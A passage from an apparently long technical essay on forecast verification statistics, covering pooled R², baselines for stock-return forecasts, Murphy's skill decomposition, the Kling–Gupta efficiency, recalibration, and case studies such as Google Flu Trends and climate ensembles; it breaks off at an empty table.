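A general formula covers these cases. Let W be the average variance within the groups, B the variance of the group means around the overall mean, and s the skill against the group means. The forecast's MSE is (1 − s)W, so

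pooled R² = 1 − (1 − s) × W / (W + B)

With s = 0, this is B/(W + B), the score of a forecast that simply predicts the group means. The same formula applies to seasons and trends if B is the variance of the seasonal cycle or the trend line. When B is much larger than W, every sensible forecast scores close to 1, so good and mediocre forecasts are hard to tell apart.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that this happens with the scores meteorologists use for yes-or-no events. They imagined a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from the local climate. The event was a temperature above zero. One island's mean temperature was above zero and the other's was equally far below. They simulated 40,000 days for each island. Skill should have been zero, but when they pooled the islands,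 all three scores they tested were positive, and the scores rose as the gap between the mean temperatures widened.

If the mean temperatures are one standard deviation above and below zero, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, always forecasting the local frequency gives an average squared error of 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13. The pooled baseline forecasts 50% everywhere and has an error of 0.25. The skill score based on squared error is therefore about 0.47, even though nobody can predict how the weather on either island will vary from day to day.

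Hamill and Juras then looked at real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day over the United States. The forecasts covered January and February from 1979 to 2003, on a grid with points about 32 km apart. They used the equitable threat score, which is the modern name for Gilbert's 1884 correction of Finley's results. When they put all the forecasts into one table, the score was 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the scores weighted by group size, it was about 0.28. On their map, most of the country scored well below 0.415.

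Part of the gap comes from weighting. In a second experiment with two islands, forecasts had no skill on the first and a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes on the second. The event was a temperature more than 2 above the mean. When it was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled threat score was 0.193, close to halfway between their separate scores of about 0 and 0.42. Hamill and Juras then tripled the temperature swings on the second island, so that the event happened there on 26% of days, compared with 2% on the first. The second island's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score to 0.50, because the second island now accounted for over 98% of the correct forecasts of the event. Scores for rain forecasts over the United States show a similar effect. They were highest along the west coast and in the south-east, where heavy rain is more common, and those regions dominate a pooled table.

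Hamill and Juras suggest two remedies. The first is to score each climate separately and, if a single number is necessary, average the scores. This needs plenty of data, because a score computed from a small group is unreliable and one extreme group can distort the average. The second is to change the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example rain in the top tenth of what each place usually gets. The new event may not be the one users care about, such as a river flooding. Hamill and Juras also recommend testing the scoring system before scoring the real forecasts, which is easy to do with any system by scoring the local average and confirming that its skill is zero.

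Weighting alone can change R² in other fields too. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (Filipović and Pasricha, 2022) forecasts monthly returns on a large set of US stocks. The model's R² was 0.78% when they pooled all stocks and months, which gives more weight to months with more stocks. It was 0.39% when they computed R² for each month and averaged the results.

### Stock returns: the historical mean or zero

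Researchers who forecast stock returns disagree about the baseline. They usually forecast the *excess return*, the return above that of a safe asset such as a Treasury bill. Campbell and Thompson forecast the market as a whole and compare each forecast with the market's average excess return up to that month. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast individual stocks and compare each forecast with zero. They argue that a single stock's past average is so noisy that it is often a worse forecast than zero.

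Both sides can be right, because the better baseline depends on how noisy the returns are. Let returns be independent from month to month, with mean μ and variance σ². Always forecasting zero has an expected squared error of σ² + μ². The average of m past months has one of σ² + σ²/m. The past average is the better forecast when

m > (σ/μ)²

Campbell and Thompson put the ratio μ/σ, called the *Sharpe ratio*, at 0.108 a month for the US market since 1871. The past average therefore needs 1/0.108² ≈ 86 months of returns, or about seven years, before it forecasts better than zero does. They had more than 55 years of returns before their first forecast, so the historical mean is the stronger baseline here.

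An individual stock is much more volatile. If its mean excess return is 1% a month and its standard deviation is 15%, the past average needs 225 months of data, almost 19 years, to match the accuracy of a zero forecast, and many companies are not listed for that long. With 30 months of data, the past average has an expected squared error of 225 + 7.5 = 232.5 in squared percentage points, against 226 for zero. Always forecasting zero would therefore give an R² of 2.8% against the past average. Similarly, Gu, Kelly and Xiu reported that measuring against the historical mean raised the monthly R² of all their methods by roughly three percentage points. That increase, which comes from using a weaker baseline, is several times larger than scores such as Filipović and Pasricha's 0.78%.

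For the market, by contrast, zero is the easier baseline to beat, so using it inflates the score. A forecaster who knew the market's true mean return and forecast it every month would score about 1.2% against zero without predicting any of the month-to-month variation. One of Campbell and Thompson's better predictors, which compares share prices with ten years of company earnings, had a monthly R² of 0.43% against the historical mean. The same forecasts would score about 1.6% against zero.

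The difference matters to an investor deciding what a predictor is worth. Campbell and Thompson calculate that using a predictor raises an investor's average return by a proportion roughly equal to its R² divided by the squared Sharpe ratio. For this predictor that is 0.43%/1.2%, or an increase of about 36%, although part of it is compensation for taking more risk. Using 1.6% instead would suggest an increase of more than 130%, but an investor could get most of that just by knowing that shares tend to beat Treasury bills.

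The score also depends on the length of the record used to calculate the historical mean. A forecaster who always gave the true mean would have an expected R² of about 1.6% against the average of the previous 60 months, but only about 0.15% against the average of more than 55 years of data. Campbell and Thompson acknowledge that their long record gives the historical mean an advantage over predictors with shorter histories, but they keep it because investors have that record too.

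Recent papers use both zero and the historical mean as baselines. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) measures forecasts of individual stocks against zero, to avoid noisy estimates of their means. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the historical mean and finds that only the dividend-price ratio robustly beats it among the standard predictors tested one at a time. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) also uses the historical mean, over a rolling window. Its linear model always has a higher squared error than that baseline, but it has a lower absolute error when it uses only one or two predictors at a time. Beating the mean on absolute error is weaker evidence of skill, because the mean is not the constant that minimizes absolute error.

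Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, forecast returns for 17 US industry portfolios, which lie between the two cases. They follow Gu, Kelly and Xiu in using zero as the baseline, and report an R² of 0.049 for their method and 0.043 for the best alternative with a fixed window of past data, an improvement of 14%. But a portfolio averages out much of the noise in individual stocks, which weakens the argument for using zero. If the industries had the same Sharpe ratio as the market, about 0.012 of each score would come from knowing their mean returns. Measured against the mean instead, the two methods would score about 0.038 and 0.032, so their ranking would stay the same but the improvement would rise to 19%.

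Capponi and colleagues also define a version of R² whose baseline is the mean of the test period, whereas Campbell and Thompson use the past average. Switching from a baseline of zero to the test-period mean can lower R² but never raise it, because that mean's squared error is never higher than zero's. Switching from zero to a noisy past average can raise R².

When the average return is close to zero, the dispute has no practical effect. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, forecast daily changes in Singapore's electricity price and scored the same models against four baselines. These are the results for two of the best:

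| Baseline | Generalized linear model | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 43.70% | 43.66% |
| Historical mean | 43.70% | 43.66% |
| Previous price | 36.85% | 37.87% |
| First-order autoregression | 27.66% | 28.83% |

Baselines of zero and the historical mean give the same scores to two decimal places. An autoregression predicts each value from the previous one using a fitted line, so it is the mixed baseline with estimated weights. Using it as the baseline lowers the linear model's score by 16 percentage points.

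The linear model leads in the first two rows and the decision trees in the last two. The ranking couldn't change if the models' errors in each row were divided by the same baseline error and every row used the same outcomes. The published scores must therefore involve another step, such as averaging over separate periods, and readers can't convert one row into another from the percentages alone.

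## Splitting skill into correlation and two kinds of bias

Forecasts A and C have the same correlation with the outcomes, but A's R² is 0.80 and C's is −0.325. B has a perfect correlation and an R² of −4.5. Murphy showed in 1988 that R² equals the squared correlation, r², minus two penalties, one for forecasts that vary by the wrong amount and another for forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

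### Deriving the identity

Write s_f and s_y for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, and "bias" for the mean forecast minus the mean outcome. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors:

MSE = bias² + var(f − y)

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is r × s_f × s_y:

MSE = bias² + s_f² + s_y² − 2r × s_f × s_y

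Now divide by s_y², which is the MSE of always forecasting the outcomes' mean, and write k for the ratio s_f/s_y:

MSE / s_y² = (bias/s_y)² + k² + 1 − 2rk

Skill against the outcomes' mean is 1 minus this quantity:

skill = 2rk − k² − (bias/s_y)²

Because (r − k)² = r² − 2rk + k², we can replace 2rk − k² with r² − (r − k)²:

skill = r² − (r − k)² − (bias/s_y)²

The derivation assumes nothing about the data except that both the forecasts and the outcomes vary. Here it is for the three forecasts:

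| Forecast | r² | (r − k)² | (bias/s_y)² | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.125 | −0.325 |

Climate forecasters still use the identity in this form. The climpred software package for checking climate forecasts includes it as "Murphy's Mean Square Error Skill Score". The example in its documentation removes the overall bias before computing the score, so if the forecasts had any overall bias, the score is higher than it would be for the forecasts as issued.

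### The three terms on a scatter plot

In a scatter plot with forecasts on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical axis, perfect forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The least-squares line fitted to the points predicts outcomes from forecasts.

The *overall bias* is the horizontal distance from the diagonal to the point where both variables equal their means, which the line always passes through. For A this point is (14, 14), which is on the diagonal. For B it is (20, 14), which is 6 to the right of the diagonal. The identity divides this distance by the standard deviation of the outcomes and squares the result, which for B gives (6/2.83)² = 4.5.

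The *conditional bias* makes the line's slope differ from the diagonal's. The line's slope is r/k, so it is parallel to the diagonal only when k = r. A's line has a slope of 1.5. When A rises by 1, the outcome rises by 1.5 on average, so A's forecasts vary too little. B's line has a slope of 0.5 because B's swings are twice as wide as they should be. The penalty also equals k² × (slope − 1)², which is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 for A and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for B.

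The correlation determines how far the points scatter around the line. Their mean squared vertical distance from the line is (1 − r²) × s_y², which is 0.8 for A and 0 for B.

The conditional bias vanishes when k equals r, not when k equals 1, which is why squared error favours smooth forecasts. For unbiased forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, skill depends on k as follows:

| k | Skill |
|---|---|
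| 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 |

If the correlation is positive and there is no overall bias, forecasts that vary too little lose some of their possible skill, but their skill never falls below zero. Forecasts that vary too much can lose any amount of skill, and their skill is negative once k exceeds 2r.

The slope is easy to misread because the least-squares line flattens with declining forecast quality only if the forecasts keep varying as much as before. *Common Verification Methods*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, describes the line as turning towards the horizontal as quality declines, using the example of marine wind forecasts whose correlation with the observed wind fell from 0.789 at 0 hours to 0.595 at 36 hours. If a forecaster instead reduces the swings in proportion to the correlation, the line stays on the diagonal and the points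 bunch together horizontally.

Swapping the axes changes the slope too. Murphy studied the line that predicts forecasts from outcomes, whose slope is rk. For forecasts without conditional bias, this equals r², which is below 1 unless the correlation is perfect. Well-calibrated forecasts will therefore be too low, on average, when the outcome was high and too high when it was low. This is unavoidable because part of what made those outcomes extreme was unpredictable.

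### r² as a ceiling

Both penalties are squares, so skill against the outcomes' mean cannot exceed r². It reaches r² only when the forecasts have no overall bias and k = r. This is why r² measures *potential skill*, the skill the same forecasts would have after an ideal straight-line correction.

The split also shows which correction would help. C loses most from its overall bias, so a shift alone raises its skill to 0.80. B needs its scale corrected too, because a shift alone leaves its skill at 0. The ICTP slides, *Verification of climate forecasts*, rank the three problems by how hard they are to fix. Overall bias is easy to remove with a record of past forecasts, and conditional bias can sometimes be removed. Correlation is the hardest to improve because that takes better information.

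If r is negative, skill can reach its ceiling of r² only if the user reverses the forecasts, so that high values become low and low values become high. The forecasts 3, 2 and 1 for outcomes of 1, 2 and 3 have r = −1 and k = 1, so their skill is 1 − 4 = −3. Without reversing them, the best a user can do is shrink them to a constant, which gives a skill of 0.

The ceiling also changes with the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a past average that differs from the outcomes' mean by m standard deviations. Its MSE is then (1 + m²) × s_y², and the identity becomes

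skill = (r² − (r − k)² − (bias/s_y)² + m²) / (1 + m²)

A past average of 16 differs from the outcomes' mean of 14 by 2, so m² = 4/8 = 0.5. A's skill is (0.80 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.87, as before, and its ceiling is (0.90 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.93. Skill against a past average can therefore be higher than r².

### Why a correlation of 0.5 can mean no skill

Suppose the forecasts have no overall bias and vary exactly as much as the outcomes, which might seem ideal. Then k = 1, and

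skill = r² − (r − 1)² = 2r − 1

| Correlation | Skill if forecasts vary as much as outcomes | Skill at the ideal scale (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, these forecasts are no more accurate than always forecasting the mean. The loss from varying too much is (1 − r)², which is negligible when the correlation is high but large when it is weak.

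This also explains why the last-value baseline beats the average only when the lag correlation is above 0.5. In a stable series, yesterday's values have the same mean and variance as today's, so k = 1.

The rule appears in the World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which covers forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. According to the 2007 text, forecasts with the same amplitude as the observations and no overall bias need a correlation above approximately 0.5 to beat climatology. The threshold is approximate because the baseline for each year is the average of the other years, which is slightly less accurate than the average of all years. With 20 years of data, the baseline's MSE is (20/19)² = 1.11 times the variance, so a correlation of 0.45 is enough. Under the standard, forecasting centres should report the correlation,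 the ratio of standard deviations and the overall bias at each point on the map, so that users can adjust the forecasts themselves.

### Anomaly correlation and potential skill

An *anomaly* is the difference between a value and the long-run average for that place and time of year. Weather forecasters often report the *anomaly correlation*, which is the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies, usually across all the points on a map. Because the long-run average is subtracted, predicting that the tropics are warmer than the poles does not raise this correlation.

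One version subtracts the sample mean from the anomalies before correlating them, like an ordinary correlation. The other uses anomalies from the long-run average without subtracting the sample mean. The ICTP slides warn that the second version is almost certain to be positive during a warming trend if the forecasts are mostly above normal, even if they cannot distinguish one year from another. For example, suppose the long-run average was 10 before the five outcomes of 14, 18, 12, 16 and 10. The constant forecast of 14 then has an anomaly of 4 every time, and the second version gives it a correlation of 0.82. The first version is undefined, because a constant forecast has no variation to correlate. The second version also measures calibration, as the slides say, but only in part. Doubling every forecast anomaly leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect forecasts whose anomalies are all too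 large.

Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, applied the split to the anomaly correlation, with climatology as the baseline. They concluded that the square of the anomaly correlation measures potential skill, not actual skill. They then examined a small sample of an American weather model's forecast maps of geopotential height (the height at which air pressure falls to a given level), made one to ten days ahead. After about four days, the model's actual skill was well below its potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. They describe this loss as the penalty for keeping weather features in the forecast that are no longer predictable.

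This is another way to describe the double penalty, in which a physical model's k stays near 1 while r falls. The anomaly correlation would rate such a model equal to a well-smoothed model with the same r. That rating fairly reflects the physical model's information about the weather, but it misleads anyone who uses the model's forecasts unadjusted.

### The splits of Theil and of Mincer and Zarnowitz

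Economists had split the MSE in similar ways two decades before Murphy's identity. Theil (1966), in *Applied economic forecasting*, used two versions:

MSE = bias² + (s_f − s_y)² + 2(1 − r) × s_f × s_y

MSE = bias² + (s_f − r × s_y)² + (1 − r²) × s_y²

The second version is Murphy's identity before dividing by the variance of the outcomes. For A it gives 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so half the error comes from conditional bias and half from imperfect correlation. The first version gives 0 + 1.08 + 0.52 = 1.6, so about two-thirds of the error is assigned to a difference in variability.

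The first version can lead forecasters to make their forecasts worse. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and unbiased forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with them and a standard deviation of 0.5. The MSE is 0.75, and no straight-line correction can lower it. In the first version, 0.25 of this comes from unequal variability. A forecaster who responded by doubling the forecasts' deviations from their mean would remove that part but raise the MSE to 1. In the second version, the corresponding part is zero.

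Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, turned the same idea into a regression. The analyst fits

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

and checks whether a is 0 and b is 1, which would put the line on the diagonal. For A the result is a = −7 and b = 1.5, and for B it is a = 4 and b = 0.5. The intercept a is not the overall bias. A has no overall bias, but its intercept is −7 because a line with a slope of 1.5 must start lower to pass through the means. Readers should therefore judge the two numbers together.

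A forecast can pass this check and still be inaccurate. For example, a forecast that always gives the true mean is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compare two methods of forecasting the daily variance of returns on a US share-index future. The first method used price movements within each day, and the second, called GARCH, did not. The Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected calibration for the first method but not for GARCH, yet the first method had the better average score, 1.775 against 2.522 (lower is better).

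They explain the contradiction with a more general split, which works for squared error and for many other scores:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Miscalibration* is how much recalibrating the forecasts with a fitted line would improve the score. *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the best constant, and *uncertainty* is that constant's score. The method using movements within the day had a miscalibration of only 0.034, far smaller than its advantage in discrimination (6.732 against 5.951). For squared error, A has a miscalibration of 0.8, a discrimination of 7.2 and an uncertainty of 8, so its score is 0.8 − 7.2 + 8 = 1.6. Dividing the discrimination by the uncertainty gives r², and dividing the miscalibration by the uncertainty gives the sum of Murphy's two penalties. The Brier score of probability forecasts has a related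 split.

### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists took the split in a different direction. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, introduced what is now called the Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (k − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

Here β is the mean forecast divided by the mean outcome. A perfect forecast has a KGE of 1, as with R², but the scores otherwise have little in common:

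| Forecast | R² | KGE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B | −4.5 | −0.09 |
| C | −0.325 | 0.57 |
| Always 14 | 0 | −0.41 |

The constant forecast beats B and C on R² but has the lowest KGE. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, derived its KGE of 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41 from k = 0, β = 1 and a correlation that is undefined but that they treat as 0. They list many studies that took a KGE of 0 as the boundary between good and bad models, apparently by analogy with R². A model with a KGE of −0.2 scores better than the mean flow on KGE, though it may still have a larger squared error.

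To show how far the two scores can diverge, Knoben and colleagues took the measured daily flow of three rivers and added a constant to each, as if a model had got everything right except the average:

| Standard deviation of flow / mean flow | Overall bias | R² | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | +39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | +40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | +97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

R² scales the bias by the standard deviation of the flow, and KGE scales it by the mean. On a steady river, a 39% error in the average flow is larger than most of the changes in flow, so R² is very low. On a river that is nearly dry between floods, doubling the average flow barely affects the fit to the flood peaks. Which score is more useful depends on whether the user is planning a water supply or preparing for floods.

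Dividing by the mean makes sense for river flow, which has a natural zero, but not for temperature in Celsius. If the three example forecasts are in degrees Celsius, converting everything to kelvins leaves R² unchanged but raises C's KGE from 0.57 to 0.63, because an error of 3 is tiny relative to a mean of 287.

Users can also weight the three parts of KGE differently. When Knoben and colleagues gave variability five times the weight of correlation or bias, the score for the third river rose from 0.03 to 0.81, with no change in the simulated flows. They see weighting as a way to match the score to its purpose. *Mean squared error, deconstructed* argues that such composite scores are inherently subjective. Murphy's split avoids this problem because its weights follow from the squared error, but choosing squared error is itself a judgement about which errors matter.

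The more serious difference is that KGE rewards forecasts for varying as much as the outcomes. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, showed that an equation fitted to maximise KGE has the same correlation with the outcomes as one fitted by least squares, but its predictions deviate 1/r times as far from their mean, which gives them the same variance as the outcomes. Its skill is therefore 2r − 1 instead of r², and no equation can maximise both scores unless the fit is perfect.

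In their simulation of a million cases, the correlation was 0.29. By their formulas, the least-squares predictions have a skill of 0.08 and a KGE of −0.01. The predictions fitted to KGE have a KGE of 0.29 but a skill of −0.43, much worse than always forecasting the mean. If the predictor is uncorrelated with the outcomes, least squares gives a flat line, but maximising KGE gives a steep one, which scores the same whether it slopes up or down.

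KGE can still be a sensible target for someone who needs simulated floods of realistic size and can accept errors in their timing. For forecasts of what will happen on a particular day, it encourages the overconfidence that Murphy and Epstein found in the weather model. Knoben and colleagues point out that Gupta and colleagues wanted to show the problems with fitting models by squared error, not to design a better measure of performance.

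### What a straight-line split misses

Both bias terms can be zero when the forecasts are visibly miscalibrated. Consider these five:

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 18 | 20 | −2 |

The mean forecast and mean outcome are both 14, and the least-squares line lies exactly on the diagonal. Murphy's split gives 0.74 − 0 − 0 = 0.74, and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression finds a = 0 and b = 1. But the forecasts are too low at both ends of their range and too high in the middle. The outcomes follow a curve exactly:

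outcome = forecast + ((forecast − 14)/2)² − 2

A user who knew the curve could remove all the error and raise the skill to 1. The r² of 0.74 is therefore the maximum skill only for straight-line corrections.

One alternative is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting correction that never gives a higher forecast a lower corrected value. Applied to these five pairs, it replaces the first two forecasts with 11.5 and matches the other three outcomes exactly, which reduces the MSE from 2.8 to 0.1. But it is so flexible that with few pairs it will fit chance patterns, which then count as miscalibration. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer a straight line for this reason and found no evidence of curvature in their applications. They suggest adding the square of the forecast, or higher powers, where a plot shows a bend.

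The split also doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. If a river model predicts every flood correctly but a day late, the errors lower r, and the lower r² makes the model seem to lack information when it only needs its dates shifted. Knoben and colleagues make a similar criticism of KGE, whose correlation term combines the timing of peaks with the shape of the rise and fall in flow.

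## Forecasts that correlate well but are badly calibrated

The squared correlation, r², is the skill a forecast would have after the best straight-line correction. That correction, *linear recalibration*, replaces each forecast with the value of the least-squares line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. For Forecast A, the line has a slope of 1.5:

| Forecast | Line | Recalibrated forecasts | Skill before | Skill after |
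|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 + 1.5 × A | 12.5, 18.5, 12.5, 15.5, 11 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 + 0.5 × B | 14, 18, 12, 16, 10 | −4.5 | 1 |
| C | −11.5 + 1.5 × C | 12.5, 18.5, 12.5, 15.5, 11 | −0.325 | 0.90 |

Each forecast's skill now equals its r². A and C have become identical, because they differed only by a constant.

### Fitting the line on earlier data

Nobody could have issued these recalibrated forecasts in advance, because the lines depend on outcomes that were not yet known. A fair test fits the line on earlier pairs and scores it on later ones. Take the three later occasions from the earlier example, when A forecasts 13, 15 and 17 and the outcomes are 14, 13 and 18. C is still 3 higher than A. A user of C could leave it alone, subtract the bias of 3 found on the first five occasions, or apply the whole line:

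| Treatment of C | Skill on the first five occasions | Skill on the three later ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.325 | −1.36 |
| Subtract 3 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| −11.5 + 1.5 × C | 0.90 | 0.375 |

Subtracting the bias helped a great deal. The full line did best on the data used to fit it but did worse than subtracting the bias alone on later occasions, when the ideal slope was 1, not 1.5.

The first five occasions were enough to suggest that the fitted line could forecast new outcomes less accurately than A itself. If an analyst leaves out one of A's five pairs at a time, fits the line to the other four and forecasts the missing outcome, the MSE is 2.56. That gives a skill of 0.68 against the constant 14, compared with 0.80 for A as issued.

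The cost of estimating a line shrinks as past pairs accumulate. If the pairs are independent and normally distributed, a line fitted to n of them has an expected squared error on new cases of

(1 − r²) × (variance of the outcomes) × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

For large n, the last two factors multiply to about 1 + 2/n. Recalibration is worthwhile when this cost is smaller than the bias it removes. Here are three forecasts with no overall bias, where k is again the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes:

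| r | k | Skill as issued | Potential skill | Past pairs needed before recalibration helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 185 |

A badly scaled forecast is worth correcting after a handful of cases. If the scaling is already nearly right, it may be better to leave the forecast uncorrected for years, particularly if there is only one pair of forecast and observation a year, as with a forecast of the coming winter.

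### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate, from web searches, the percentage of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. It estimated the current week's percentage one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure. Google's developers tested 50 million common search queries by how closely each tracked the CDC figures in nine regions, and combined the best 45. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the data used to fit the model, and 0.97 with 42 later weeks that the developers had held back.

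The second figure was out of sample, but it covered little more than one ordinary flu season. Anything that peaks every winter will correlate with flu in such a test. Searches for high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season, were among the top 100 queries, though not among the 45 that Google used.

In spring 2009 a new flu virus caused a pandemic, and Flu Trends missed the first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared its estimates with ten seasons of official data. They measured each epidemic by adding up, week by week, how far the percentage of visits for flu-like illness rose above its normal level for the time of year. These are the national results:

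| Epidemic | Squared correlation | Official total | Flu Trends total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 0.91 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 0.98 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012/13 (updated model) | 0.90 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

The squared correlation was at least 0.90 both when Flu Trends missed an epidemic almost entirely and when it estimated one at nearly three times its actual size. Google and CDC staff had reviewed the original model by its correlations and concluded that it "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking how well a model estimates when each epidemic starts and peaks, and how large it is.

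In 2012/13, Google Flu Trends' estimates rose by 1.91 points for every one-point rise in the official figure. Dividing this slope by r gives a k of about 2, so the estimates varied twice as much as the official figures. With r² at 0.90, the conditional bias alone reduces skill against the outcomes' mean to about −0.23, before any penalty for overall bias. That penalty must also have been large, since Flu Trends estimated the peak at 10.6% of visits when the official figure was 6.1%. The problem was not limited to that winter, as Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

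The high correlation was less impressive than it looked even as a measure of association. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, compared Flu Trends with the previous week's CDC figure used as an estimate of the current week. For the 2012/13 season:

| | Flu Trends | Last week's CDC figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the official figure | 0.926 | 0.924 |
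| RMSE (percentage points) | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between week-to-week changes | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Flu rises and falls smoothly over a season, so last week's figure correlated with this week's almost as well as Flu Trends did, and its RMSE was less than a quarter of that of Flu Trends. The last row is the best evidence that the searches contained new information, because Flu Trends followed week-to-week changes much better than last week's figure did, although it greatly exaggerated the level.

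Researchers have therefore tried to recover that information by recalibrating the estimates. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, rescaled the estimates using the relation between their relative changes and those in the official figures. In the 29 weeks over three seasons when flu was above its seasonal baseline, 17 of the rescaled estimates came within 10% of the official figure, compared with 2 of the originals. But they had studied that relation on data from 2010 to 2014, which include those weeks, so the result is partly a fit to known outcomes.

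Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, fitted their correction only on data available before each week. The correction used the latest three weeks of official figures and Flu Trends estimates, and allowed for nonlinear relations. It reduced the MSE by 44% across four seasons, and by 80% in 2012/13. They also argue that critics had exaggerated the original errors by comparing Flu Trends with final CDC figures, when officials at the time had only provisional ones. This is a fair point for most seasons, when the MSE of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures, but in 2012/13 it was 33 times as large.

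Some of the improvement came from the official figures used in the correction rather than from rescaling the searches. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* separates the two effects by comparing constantly refitted models with and without Flu Trends. It reports that adding Flu Trends reduced the out-of-sample MAE by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the models used.

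Yang and colleagues show that this kind of repair can fail. They combined Flu Trends with the three latest official figures and refitted the weights every week on the preceding two years. From 2009 to 2015, the combination's RMSE was 9% lower than that of last week's figure. In 2012/13, it was 28% higher, because the previous two years were a poor guide to how people searched that winter. Their own method, ARGO, reweights the individual search queries instead of Google's total, and its RMSE that season was 31% lower than that of last week's figure.

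The cause of the change is uncertain. Heavy news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Google had also begun suggesting related searches, which could have raised search counts without any change in illness.

### Climate ensembles whose average moves too little

Flu Trends varied too much in 2012/13, but some seasonal climate forecasts vary too little. Forecasters make them by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and averaging the runs, which are together called an *ensemble*. Chance differences between runs tend to cancel in the average, leaving the *signal* they share. The average should vary less than real winters, which are also affected by chance. How much less depends on how predictable the winters are, and the right value of k is r.

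For the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), the average often varies even less than that. The NAO is the fluctuation in the air pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland, and it strongly affects winter weather in Europe. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues describe a puzzle first reported in 2014 in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (2024). In several forecasting systems, the ensemble average correlates better with the real NAO than with individual runs of the same model. If the model were right, reality would behave like one more run, and the two correlations would be equal.

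Researchers divide the first correlation by the second to get the *ratio of predictable components*. If each run is the signal plus independent noise, the covariance between the signal and a run is the variance of the signal, so their correlation is the signal's standard deviation divided by the run's. If the runs also vary as much as real winters, this correlation equals k, and the ratio is r/k, the slope of the recalibration line. Weisheimer and colleagues suggest using that slope as a simpler check on whether the predicted signal is too weak.

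One study they cite found that the NAO signal was too weak by a factor of about 2. For example, if r is 0.6 and k is 0.3, the slope is 2 and the skill is 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. The forecasts still beat the average, unlike a flu estimate that varies twice as much as the outcomes. But a reader of the raw forecast will expect a nearly normal winter when the evidence points to a markedly mild or cold one.

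The number of runs complicates the diagnosis. An average of a few runs still contains noise, which lowers its correlation with the outcomes and makes it vary more. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, gives formulas for both effects. Suppose that an unlimited number of runs would give r = 0.6 and k = 0.2, so that the true signal deficit is a factor of 3:

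| Runs | r | k | Slope | Skill as issued | Potential skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
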